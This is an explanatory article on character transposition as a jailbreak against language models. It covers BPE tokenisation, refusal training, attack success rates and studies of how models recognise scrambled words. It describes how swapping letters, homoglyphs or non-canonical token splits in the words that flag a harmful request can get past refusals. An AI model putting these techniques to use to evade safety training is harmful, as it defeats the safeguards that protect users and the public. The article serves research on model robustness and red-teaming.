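# Scrambled letters in sensitive words: character transposition as a jailbreak and as a probe of keyword recognition in language models

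## Background: tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

Character transposition is the swapping of two adjacent letters in a word, as when "museum" becomes "musuem". People often do this by accident when typing, and readers hardly notice. Chatbots built on large language models usually cope with it too. But developers also train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A model that would refuse a harmful request when it is spelled correctly sometimes answers when letters are swapped in the words that mark it as harmful. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, trace much of this failure to the way software cuts text into pieces before a model receives it.

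### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

A language model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokeniser, first divides the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. In the vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, "the" is number 1169, "t" is 83 and "he" is 258 (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*). The number 1169 doesn't show that the word begins with a t, so a model can learn about spelling only indirectly.

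Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE). Philip Gage published the method in 1994 as a way to compress data. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to translation systems, whose vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words lacked many names and compounds.

BPE starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbours in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and counts again. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a miniature text in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair e+s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". No pair is more frequent (s+t ties with it), so e+s becomes the first merge. The next merge joins es+t, which also occurs nine times, into "est". Ignoring the end-of-word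 marker, the next merges are l+o and then lo+w, which occur seven times each. At that point "low" is one unit and "newest" has gone from six units to four: n, e, w, est.

The developer chooses the number of merges in advance, and the vocabulary size is that number plus the number of starting characters. Most current tokenisers start from bytes instead of characters, which makes no difference for plain English letters because each takes one byte. They also learn many more merges. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives vocabulary sizes of about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3.2 and about 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3.

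Once learning ends, the list of merges stays fixed. To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The table below shows how a tokeniser with five merges, invented for illustration, encodes "garden". A real list has tens of thousands of merges or more.

| Merge, in learned order | "garden" after this merge | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | g, a, r, d, e, n | 6 |
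| 1. e + n | g, a, r, d, en | 5 |
| 2. a + r | g, ar, d, en | 4 |
| 3. d + en | g, ar, den | 3 |
| 4. g + ar | gar, den | 2 |
| 5. gar + den | garden | 1 |

Merge 5 applies only because merges 3 and 4 have already built both halves of the word, and those merges depend on merges 1 and 2. The pieces must also be adjacent and in the right order. The word "end" has the same letters as "den", but merge 1 turns it into en, d. Merge 3 applies only when d comes before en, so "end" stays at two tokens. Swapping two letters can therefore prevent an early merge and the later merges that depend on it.

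A BPE tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order every time, so it always produces the same tokens for the same text. This sequence is the text's canonical tokenisation. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, add that BPE tokens do not cross the spaces between words, so a word written the same way gets the same tokens wherever it occurs.

Other sequences from the same vocabulary can spell the same word. The toy vocabulary has eleven entries (six letters and five merged units) and can spell "garden" in ten ways, including gar, den and g, ar, d, en. Only the single token "garden" is canonical. Canonical pieces can look unnatural. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which the Llama 3 tokeniser splits into p, enguin, although peng, uin would also spell it. The canonical sequence is not always the shortest. Vieira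 and colleagues show that GPT-2's tokeniser splits the made-up word "Thinging" into three tokens, T, hing, ing, although Th, inging would spell it in two.

A token sequence is canonical if converting it to text and tokenising that text again produces the same tokens. A model normally trains only on canonical sequences, because its training text passes through the same tokeniser.

A misspelt word also has a canonical tokenisation, which is the one the tokeniser normally produces for that misspelling. Typing "musuem" instead of "museum" changes the text but not how the tokeniser works. A different intervention keeps the correct spelling and changes only the tokens, by splitting "museum" at unusual places. Researchers have studied both, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

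### How a model scores the next token

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e raised to a token's logit by the sum of e raised to each logit in the vocabulary. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same request can get different answers on different tries. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next one.

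Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design in which the computation passes through a stack of layers, often around thirty in models of modest size. Each token number first selects a vector, a list of numbers that the model has learned for that token. The vector is the starting value of a running total, one for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in:

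stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward network (FFN) then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the total and compares it with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The closeness of each match is that token's logit. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes this process as addition through the layers followed by one readout at the end. The logits for the next token come from the last position in the prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that this position matters so much because attention only reaches backwards, so no other position has access to the entire prompt.

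The FFN in each layer typically has thousands of neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each neuron as having an input vector and an output vector. The product of the input vector with the residual stream, passed through a simple nonlinear function, gives a single number called the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that the input vector detects a pattern in the preceding text and the output vector favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern, an interpretation many researchers have since used.

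Since everything enters the stream by addition, a researcher can estimate what a single neuron contributes to the logit of a single token, such as "Sorry", by multiplying the neuron's activation by the dot product of its output vector and the stored vector for "Sorry". This estimate covers only the direct effect. Later layers may amplify or cancel the neuron's output, and the final rescaling depends on the whole stream. A large estimate therefore doesn't prove that the neuron causes anything, but it is a reason to test the neuron by switching it off.

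### How models learn to refuse

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, including instructions for causing harm. Developers next fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Some of this training has the model imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), and some uses human preferences.

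In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, either method makes refusing more likely. Geh and colleagues describe this as shifting probability from harmful responses to harmless ones.

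A model produces a refusal learned in this way through the same computation as any other text, without first checking a list of forbidden topics. (Many companies also place filters around their models, but these are separate programs.) Fine-tuning makes the model tend to give high logits, under certain inputs, to the words that begin a refusal. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) locates the decision at the first token of the answer, where refusals tend to open with "I" or "Sorry" and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here". Later experiments rely on the logit gap, which compares the scores of these two groups of openings. This proxy is convenient but imperfect, because "I" can also begin "I can help with that", and an answer that opens with "Sure" may go on to say nothing dangerous.

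### Jailbreaks and attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Many familiar jailbreaks rely on the meaning of the prompt, such as asking the model to play a character who has no rules or presenting the request as part of a story. Letter scrambling changes the spelling of the request while keeping its meaning, at least for a human reader.

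Researchers report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = requests that drew a harmful answer ÷ requests tested

The requests usually come from a public collection made for this kind of test, such as HarmBench or AdvBench. A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries each request got and who decided that an answer was harmful.

The number of tries can greatly change the ASR. Suppose each altered version of a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer, and tries are independent. With one try per request, the expected ASR is 1%. With 200 tries, counting a request as broken if any of them works, the same model's expected ASR is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends many randomly altered versions of one request, relies on this effect. Actual curves look different because real requests differ in difficulty and real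 tries are not fully independent. Which figure is relevant depends on how many times an attacker can try before somebody notices.

The cheapest judge is a program that searches each answer for refusal phrases and counts a success when it finds none. It would therefore count gibberish as a success. This is a problem when testing scrambled text, because a model that fails to understand a request may produce an answer that neither refuses nor helps an attacker. Human judges do better but are slow and expensive, so many studies have another language model read the answers. Geh and colleagues warn that model judges also often fail to detect answers that neither refuse nor properly address the request.

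Attacks also differ in the access they require. Some use gradients, which measure how much a small change in each number that goes into a computation would change the result. Computing a gradient requires a copy of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), because it involves running the model forwards and then working back through all its layers, a process called backpropagation. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack from 2023, uses gradients to choose the tokens of an odd-looking string that it appends to a request.

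Random letter scrambling is a text-only attack, meaning the attacker only sends prompts and reads the replies. Such attacks can be tried on any chatbot that accepts typed text, including those whose developers keep the weights private.

"Gradient-free" is a broader term than "text-only". It covers any method that needs only forward runs of the model, including methods that read logits or neuron activations. Liu and colleagues use one such method, a probe based on letter swaps. They estimate that gradient-based methods for ranking neurons take roughly three times as much memory. The probe still requires a copy of the model, though, because a chatbot's replies don't include neuron activations.

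## How swapping two letters changes the token sequence

The toy tokeniser's five merges turn "garden" into a single token. If someone swaps the a and the r and types "graden", merge 1 still joins e and n into en. Merge 2 fails because it joins an a to an r directly after it, and here the a is followed by a d. Merge 3 still joins d and en into den. Merge 4 needs the ar that merge 2 would have built, and merge 5 needs the gar that merge 4 would have built, so both fail. The tokeniser stops at g, r, a, den.

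The table below adds four other altered forms. Two of them contain characters that "garden" lacks, so the toy vocabulary also includes a capital G and the digit 3 as starting characters. The last row ignores the marker that real tokenisers use to record a space.

| Text | Edit | Fails directly | Fails as a result | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garden | none | none | none | garden (1) |
| gadren | r and d swapped | merges 2 and 3 | merges 4 and 5 | g, a, d, r, en (5) |
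| graden | a and r swapped | merge 2 | merges 4 and 5 | g, r, a, den (4) |
| Garden | capital letter | merge 4 | merge 5 | G, ar, den (3) |
| gard3n | 3 in place of e | merge 1 | merges 3 and 5 | gar, d, 3, n (4) |
| gar den | space inserted | merge 5 | none | gar, den (2) |

How many merges a swap undoes depends on where it falls. In "garden", swapping the r and d at the join between gar and den separates a from r and d from en, so only en stays merged and the word becomes five tokens. The other four swaps of neighbouring letters produce "agrden", "graden", "garedn" and "gardne", each of which keeps either gar or den whole and gives four tokens. A tokeniser with different merges would have its joins elsewhere, so this result is specific to the toy table and doesn't apply to the middles of words in general.

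Swaps are so disruptive because BPE merges only neighbouring units. "garden" contains five neighbouring pairs: ga, ar, rd, de and en. Swapping r and d keeps ga and en but replaces the other three with ad, dr and re. A swap inside a word normally breaks three pairs, and a swap at either end breaks two. Replacing one letter breaks two pairs at most, and inserting a space breaks one. The number of broken pairs is only a rough guide to the number of tokens. Capitalising the g in "garden" breaks only one pair but still takes the word from one token to three.

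Published examples from real tokenisers show the same loss of the whole-word token. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, while the typo "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", also one token, which becomes "ass" and "sembly" when typed with an extra s. Both typos add a letter instead of swapping two, but swaps can cause the same two problems. A piece may be a common word with an unrelated meaning, like "you", or a rare string that a model has had little training on, like "sembly".

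Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured how letter swaps change the tokens in whole prompts. They altered a tenth of the words in 500 school maths problems and encoded the result for Llama 3.1 8B. With one swap in each altered word, the prompts grew from 59 tokens to 62. About 92% of the tokens still matched the clean version, and the changes were concentrated in the altered words. Neighbouring-key typos gave almost identical figures.

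Not every swap splits a word into more tokens. Swapping the two t's in "letter" changes nothing, and swapping the middle letters of "form" gives "from", another ordinary word. Common typos can also have their own tokens. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokeniser trained on web pages full of "teh" is more likely to store it as a single token than a tokeniser trained on carefully edited text.

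### Transposition and other edits

In a word of n letters, c₁c₂…cₙ, a transposition at position i swaps cᵢ and cᵢ₊₁. The new word has the same letters and length as the old one, and there are n − 1 possible positions. Zhu and colleagues call this edit a character swap and illustrate it with "problem" and "porblem".

Scrambling covers any reordering of the letters. The six letters of "garden" have 720 possible orders, but a single transposition can produce only five of them. If the first and last letters stay in place, there are 23 orders besides the correct one. Repeated transpositions can produce any scramble, but some take many. Reversing "garden" to "nedrag" takes 15. No merge in the toy table applies to "nedrag", so it stays at six tokens.

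A letter substitution replaces one letter with another, so the original letter is lost. Zhu and colleagues imitate fast typing this way, turning "reason" into "reaspn". Li and colleagues tested about 520,000 single-character "swaps", but each replaced one letter with another, so none was a transposition. They report that every edit changed the token sequence. This had to happen if the tokens convert back into the text exactly, because two different texts then cannot share a token sequence. The result doesn't show how badly any edit fragmented a word.

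Many tokenisers cut text into sections before applying any merges, and no token can cross from one section into another. Replacing a letter with a digit, as in "gard3n", can add cuts as well as change a character. Altıntaş and colleagues list the cutting rules for fourteen widely used tokenisers. GPT-2's rule, for instance, cuts wherever letters meet digits, so it always splits "gard3n" into gard, 3 and n before merging.

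Changing a letter's case also works as a substitution. A tokeniser that doesn't convert capitals has separate vocabulary entries for G and g, so it treats them as unrelated symbols even though a reader sees the same letter.

Inserting a space into a word keeps all its letters in order and guarantees a split, because the usual tokenisers cut text at spaces before merging. For this reason, Li and colleagues use inserted spaces as an experimental probe. A transposition may not split the word, as with "from" and "teh".

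Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters in the world's writing systems, makes other edits possible because some characters are invisible and others look just like English letters. If somebody replaces the a in "garden" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, a reader notices nothing, but merge 2 in the toy table fails and the word becomes four tokens, as many as "graden". Adding a character can disrupt a word's tokens less than replacing one. Li and colleagues tried eight kinds of Unicode edit on Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, and explain that the added characters put new tokens beside a word without splitting it.

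Some tokenisers clean up unusual characters before splitting text into tokens. Of the fourteen that Altıntaş and colleagues compare, eleven give invisible zero-width characters their own tokens, one passes them on as three bytes, and two convert or delete them. Such cleaning can't repair a transposition, because both swapped letters are ordinary characters.

### Different tokens for unchanged text

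An experimenter can also keep the text the same and change only how it is split into tokens. Llama 3's tokeniser splits "penguin" into p, enguin, which is the canonical tokenisation. Any other split, such as peng, uin, is non-canonical. A chatbot user can't produce a non-canonical split by typing, because the tokeniser always encodes text the canonical way. The experimenter has to pass the token numbers directly to the model.

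Such sequences also arise without an attack. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, note that developers sometimes remove vocabulary entries or replace the tokeniser after pretraining, which changes how the same text splits into tokens.

One way to count the valid tokenisations of a text is to draw it as a row of points, with one point before the first letter and one after each letter. Every token that matches a stretch of the text becomes an arrow from the start of that stretch to its end. Each route along the arrows from the first point to the last is one tokenisation.

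The number of routes to a point is the total number of routes to all the points with arrows leading to it. For "garden" in the original toy vocabulary, one route leads to the point after g and one to the point after ga. Three routes lead to the point after gar, with r, ar or gar as the final token. The points after gard and garde also have three routes each, because the only tokens ending there are the single letters d and e. Ten routes lead to the final point, of which three end with n, three with en, three with den, and one is the single token "garden".

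The number of tokenisations grows exponentially with length because choices in different parts of a text multiply. Ignoring the spaces, two separate copies of "garden" have 10 × 10 = 100 tokenisations, and ten copies have ten billion. If each of k words in a text has at least two valid divisions, the text has at least 2ᵏ tokenisations. The arrow diagram remains manageable because longer text adds arrows to it without requiring every route to be listed. Geh and colleagues built a version that also tracks how far each route departs from the canonical one, and it had fewer than 1,600 arrows for 20-character strings.

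They measure this departure with an edit distance that counts inserted tokens but not deleted ones. Changing "p", "enguin" to "peng", "uin" requires deleting both old tokens and inserting two new ones, so the distance is 2. The distance from the single token "garden" is 2 for "gar", "den" and 6 for the six separate letters. The distance cannot exceed the number of characters in the text.

An appendix in the same paper offers a shortcut that counts the boundaries present in one sequence and missing from the other. This gives a different answer for "penguin". The canonical boundary falls after the first letter and the alternative after the fourth, so only one boundary differs and the distance would be 1. The first definition is safer for interpreting the paper's results because the search algorithm counts each inserted token.

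Most tokenisations are a moderate distance from the canonical one. Excluding the canonical one, "garden" has one toy tokenisation at distance 2, two at distance 3, three at distance 4, two at distance 5 and one at distance 6. Geh and colleagues found a similar distribution for the string "tokenization". A uniform random draw would therefore seldom return sequences very close to or very far from the canonical one, so the researchers sample separately at each distance.

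Zheng and colleagues use a simpler measure, the length ratio, which is the number of tokens divided by the number in the canonical tokenization. It is 1 for peng, uin, even though neither canonical token remains. The ratio thus measures fragmentation, while the edit distance also reflects changes that leave the number of tokens the same. To obtain a range of ratios, they used BPE-dropout, which skips merges at random, with skip probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

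Skipping merge 2 while encoding the correctly spelled "garden" gives g, a, r, den. The transposed "graden" gives g, r, a, den, the same four tokens in another order. Comparing the two can separate the effect of losing the whole-word token from the effect of putting the letters in the wrong order, which a typo normally combines. *Investigating Neurons and Heads* applies this idea to real models with a control set of correctly spelled words, each split at random into as many tokens as its misspelt counterpart.

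How much a transposition can fragment a word depends on the language. Ghosh and Jyothi treat the length of the canonical sequence as the practical minimum number of tokens and one token per character as the maximum. Qwen 3's tokeniser already splits text in Bengali, Tamil and seven other languages almost character by character, so a transposition in those languages has few long tokens to break.

### WordPiece, Unigram and byte tokenisers

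The chain of failed merges occurs only in BPE. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) names two other well-known methods, WordPiece and Unigram. "WordPiece" originally referred to a BPE-based method, but now usually refers to the method that Google's language model BERT uses.

WordPiece doesn't use a merge list when encoding. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) explains that it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the rest. With the toy vocabulary, it keeps "garden" whole. No entry starts with "gr", so it splits "graden" into g, r, a and den. (Real WordPiece vocabularies also mark pieces that continue a word, which this example omits.) The result is the same as under BPE, but here it happens because the swap shortens the longest available match.

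As *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020) describes, WordPiece can also replace an entire word with a single "unknown" token, which happens if any part of the word matches nothing in the vocabulary. The toy vocabulary has no 3, so "gard3n" would become unknown even though "gar" matches. A transposition seldom causes this because it introduces no new characters. Most BPE tokenisers in current use avoid the problem by breaking an unfamiliar character into bytes.

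Unigram gives every token a probability and normally encodes a word using the valid division whose token probabilities have the highest product. A swap leaves fewer valid divisions to choose from. In the toy vocabulary, "garden" has ten, "graden" has three and "gadren" has two. The three for "graden" all begin g, r, a and differ in how they divide "den". Neither misspelling can use the whole-word token for "garden", however high its probability. A model's documentation doesn't always make its tokenisation method clear. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Google describes the Gemma 2 tokeniser as Unigram, while a widely used software version labels it BPE.

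Whatever the method, a misspelt word's tokens can have quite different vectors from those of the correct word. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a test of two French versions of BERT on 100 naturally misspelt words from each of three collections of text. Cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction, averaged 19% between the tokens of the misspelt and correct words in legal texts, 27% in emails and 39% in medical texts. The test included all sorts of misspellings, so it doesn't give a figure for transpositions alone.

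Purely byte-level tokenisers don't merge bytes into larger tokens, so swapping two letters can't break a whole-word token into rare fragments. ByT5, a Google model, keeps every byte as a separate token and needs a vocabulary of only 259 entries. It encodes "garden" as six tokens and "graden" as the same six with the second and third exchanged.

Byte-level tokenisation makes token sequences longer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models, identical apart from their tokenisers, on about 100 billion tokens each. Those tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's byte-level tokeniser and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's, so the byte-level model needed nearly five times as many tokens for the same amount of text.

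## Whether the meaning survives for the model

Researchers who study letter scrambling usually assume that it changes the tokens but keeps the meaning. "Keeps the meaning" could mean that a person can still read the word, that a model can still tell which word it was, or that a model does its task as well as it would on clean text. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a person may read "graden" without trouble while a small model fails to connect it with gardens, and a model that recognises the word may still get the final answer wrong.

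### How people read scrambled words

A text in scrambled words that spread by email in 2003 claimed Cambridge University had discovered that letter order doesn't matter as long as the first and last letters stay in place. The supposed effect later became known as "typoglycemia". Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, call it an internet meme with no specific science behind it, though they accept that people can recognise scrambled common words to some extent.

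The closest real source is Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham. He found that skilled readers could still understand a text after he randomised the middle letters of its words. But they read such text more slowly. In *Raeding Wrods With Jubmled Lettres* (2006), Keith Rayner and colleagues reported that swapped letters inside words slowed readers by about 11%, swaps at the ends of words by 26% and swaps at the beginnings by 36%.

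The rule in the email also changes text less than it seems to. It leaves every word of up to three letters intact and allows only one change to a four-letter word. It can make two words indistinguishable, as with "form" and "from", but *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) found few such cases in the British National Corpus, and the context often showed which word the writer meant. The paper also compares three BERT models, one trained on clean text, one on text with scrambled inner letters and one on text with every letter of each word reordered. Training on scrambled inner letters gave results close to training on clean text, while full reordering lost information.

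Text with scrambled inner letters therefore contains most of what a reader needs to understand it. But that BERT model was trained on scrambled text, while an ordinary chatbot is trained mostly on correctly spelled text.

### Asking a model for the original word

In 2023 Cao and colleagues gave several models 418 scrambled sentences from recent news, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. They told the models that the letters in the words were scrambled and asked for the original sentences. Even when all the letters of every word were in random order, GPT-4 reduced the number of single-character edits needed to restore the originals by 95%. The other models came fairly close to GPT-4 when the first and last letters stayed in place, but fell far behind when every letter could move.

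The researchers also scrambled maths word problems but left the numerals intact. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 67% on clean questions to 64% on fully scrambled ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 53% to 30%. So three years ago a strong model could undo heavy scrambling and use the recovered text without being told to restore it first.

Small models do much worse. Li and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 20 fragmented safety words. For each word, the model had to complete a sentence saying what the word refers to. Qwen 2.5 7B recovered 60% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B 45%, Mistral 7B 40%, Qwen 3 4B 35% and Gemma 3 4B 30%.

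The test used only 20 words, so each one counts for five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78% for the best model and from 15% to 52% for the worst, so even the ranking is uncertain. Li and colleagues also computed no random baseline. Blind guessing would seldom produce the right word, but the first fragment alone might be enough to identify it, and a test with only that fragment would have shown how often. They also don't specify whether they fragmented these words with swaps, spaces or some other edit. The test shows that small models recognise some damaged words but miss many.

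### How a model rebuilds a word from its pieces

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama 2 7B internally rebuilds a word from its pieces. They took words that the tokeniser stores whole, such as "cats", and split them at random into two to five tokens, such as "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they compared the residual stream at the last token with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. They counted "cats" as recovered if the closest vector was the one for "cats".

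At the best layer, about halfway through the model, the test recovered more than 80% of the split words. It recovered about 40% of words with typos, which were made by swapping two adjacent letters, deleting a letter or adding one. Counting a word as recovered if it appeared at any layer raised these figures to 93% and 66%. Unfamiliar tokens alone therefore do limited damage, and wrong letters do considerably more. The typo figure pools all three kinds of error, so transpositions alone might score higher or lower. A word that fails the test may also still influence the model in a form the test doesn't detect.

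Kaplan and colleagues describe the rebuilding as two steps. In the first few layers, attention brings information from the earlier pieces to the last one. The FFN then adds a vector that points towards the whole word. They found that the FFN did this for 85% of the words they examined, in layers before the word became recognisable in the stream.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested these steps with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Llama 2 7B rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". Both splits end in the same piece, so the difference must come from what attention carries over from the first piece. In the second of the model's 32 layers, they copied the attention output at the last piece from the "poor" run into the "error" run. The later layers then moved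 towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this change alone closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a successful one.

The study also used pairs that share a first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both start with "fo". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the FFN output in the same layer closed 53%. Attention evidently passes on the identity of the first piece, and the FFN combines it with the last piece. This division between attention and the FFN appeared in all twelve models.

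A model can fail to rebuild a word even when it is spelled correctly. Llama 2 predicts sensible next words such as "technology" when "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", but it predicts "raft" when the split is "advance" and "d", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft". Words split into more pieces also take more layers to rebuild. The stream contained most of the necessary information by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Busigin and Pinter used only correctly spelled words, so their results can't show whether the same steps also recover a word whose letters have been swapped.

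Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, scrambled the inner letters of words at least ten letters long, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, and measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last token of the scrambled word and the residual stream at the intact word. The match was nearly perfect by the last layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but the similarity reached only about 0.5 when all of them were.

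Swapping two inner letters moves a quarter of the inner letters in a ten-letter word, but half of those in "garden". These results are therefore encouraging for single swaps in long words, but they may not extend to short ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the representations of heavily scrambled words moved away from those of the originals in the later layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model reinterprets the scrambled words as unrelated ones.

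Removing the rest of the sentence hardly changed the scores, so Wei and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on a word's letters. *Investigating Neurons and Heads* gives context a larger role. In its tests, models had to name a word from its definition after a random character was inserted into one important word of the definition. Many neurons in the middle layers, where models combine information from the whole sentence, responded to the typos. The Gemma 2 models had answered every question correctly without typos. With typos, accuracy fell to 86% for the model with 2 billion parameters, 93% for the one with 9 billion and 95% for the one with 27 billion.

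Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to typos lowered the smallest model's score from 86% to 73%, and its score on clean definitions from 100% to 84%. These neurons evidently help with reading in general, so a strong response to altered words doesn't show that a neuron is specialized for them.

### How models learn spelling

To connect "graden" with "garden", a model needs some knowledge of the letters its token numbers stand for. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) measured this knowledge by training a small classifier to decide from a token's vector whether the token contained a given letter. Half of the examples contained the letter, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 84.0% with vectors from GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), 75.5% with GPT-2 and 67.1% with BERT.

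To find out where the knowledge comes from, Sato and Sasano trained a small GPT-style model on normal and altered web text. With normal text, the model scored 66.7%. Replacing every letter with a random one should have lowered the score to 50%, but it fell only to 58.2%. When the tokens were whole words instead of BPE pieces, it did fall to 50.0%, so the extra information came from the BPE merges.

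The toy tokeniser shows how this can happen. Merge 4 joins g and ar whenever they meet, so within a word a model never sees the token g followed by the token ar, though it does see g followed by other tokens. Over billions of tokens, a model can learn from such gaps which letters the tokens begin and end with.

Meaning helps too. Words that share letters often share meaning, as "garden" and "gardener" do. When the researchers broke this link by giving each token a fixed random spelling, which kept the grammar, the score fell to 53.8%.

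The classifier did best on tokens of up to three letters (80.4%) and worst on those of seven or more (62.3%). A model's spelling knowledge is therefore least accessible for long whole-word tokens, the ones a swap breaks up. The test also covers only which letters a token contains, not their order, which is all that differs between "garden" and "graden".

A model may learn some misspellings directly, by seeing them in the same contexts as the correct words. Li and colleagues attribute models' ability to understand fragments to messy text in pretraining. Cao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for GPT-4 but could not test it without access to the model.

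### How much performance falls

Tests that split unchanged text into non-canonical tokens isolate the effect of unfamiliar tokens. Geh and colleagues wrote 15 four-choice questions and drew 128 tokenisations of each question at every distance from the canonical one. They checked whether the model gave the correct answer the highest probability. In three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, accuracy declined smoothly as the distance grew.

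Fifteen questions is a small sample, but Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern on 20 benchmarks. When they split prompts into tokens at random, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73%. When they made each character a separate token, the models kept 91%, 79% and 62%, respectively.

Models without fine-tuning instead produced garbled text full of doubled and misplaced letters, though some of it was clearly about the question. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these models understand the prompt but treat it as misspelt and imitate the mistakes. A garbled answer is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to understand the prompt.

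Transpositions also put letters in the wrong order, and they can reduce accuracy much more. Zhu and colleagues swapped two adjacent letters in a tenth of the words in each prompt. The table shows the share of wrong answers on school maths problems and on yes/no questions about a passage. The first four models answered 1,000 questions per task in each of three runs, and the OpenAI models answered 100.

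| Model | Maths, clean | Maths, swaps | Yes/no, clean | Yes/no, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 80% | 15% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20% | 41% | 13% | 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 16% | 43% | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 33% | 10% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 3% | 18% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 4% | 27% | 11% | 14% |

Even GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the study, made several times as many mistakes in maths after the swaps. Extended reasoning didn't help and may have increased the errors, although 100 questions are too few to be sure. GPT-5.4's results on the yes/no questions hardly changed. A passage usually contains enough other clues to make up for a scrambled word.

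Part of the loss in maths comes from swapped digits rather than failed comprehension. Changing "48 apples" to "84 apples" creates a different problem, and no reader could tell that anything had changed. Of the problems that four open models had solved in clean form, they got 77% wrong when a swap hit a numeral and 33% wrong when it didn't. The 33% is still a substantial loss, and it comes from words that a person could read. Cao and colleagues protected the numerals, which may be one reason GPT-4 lost so little in their test.

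The maths result for Llama 3.1 8B also needs caution. In the main experiment, the swaps lowered its accuracy from 70% to 42%. In a separate test in the same paper, with 500 problems and the same share of altered words, accuracy fell only from 69% to 68%. Zhu and colleagues note that this second result doesn't fit their account, but they don't explain why it differs so much from the first.

A later experiment gives firmer evidence about which swaps reduce accuracy. The researchers added irrelevant sentences to maths problems, then swapped letters either in those sentences or in the parts needed for the solution. Swaps in the relevant parts lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for swaps in the irrelevant sentences. The effect depends mostly on which words are scrambled and whether the rest of the prompt can replace them.

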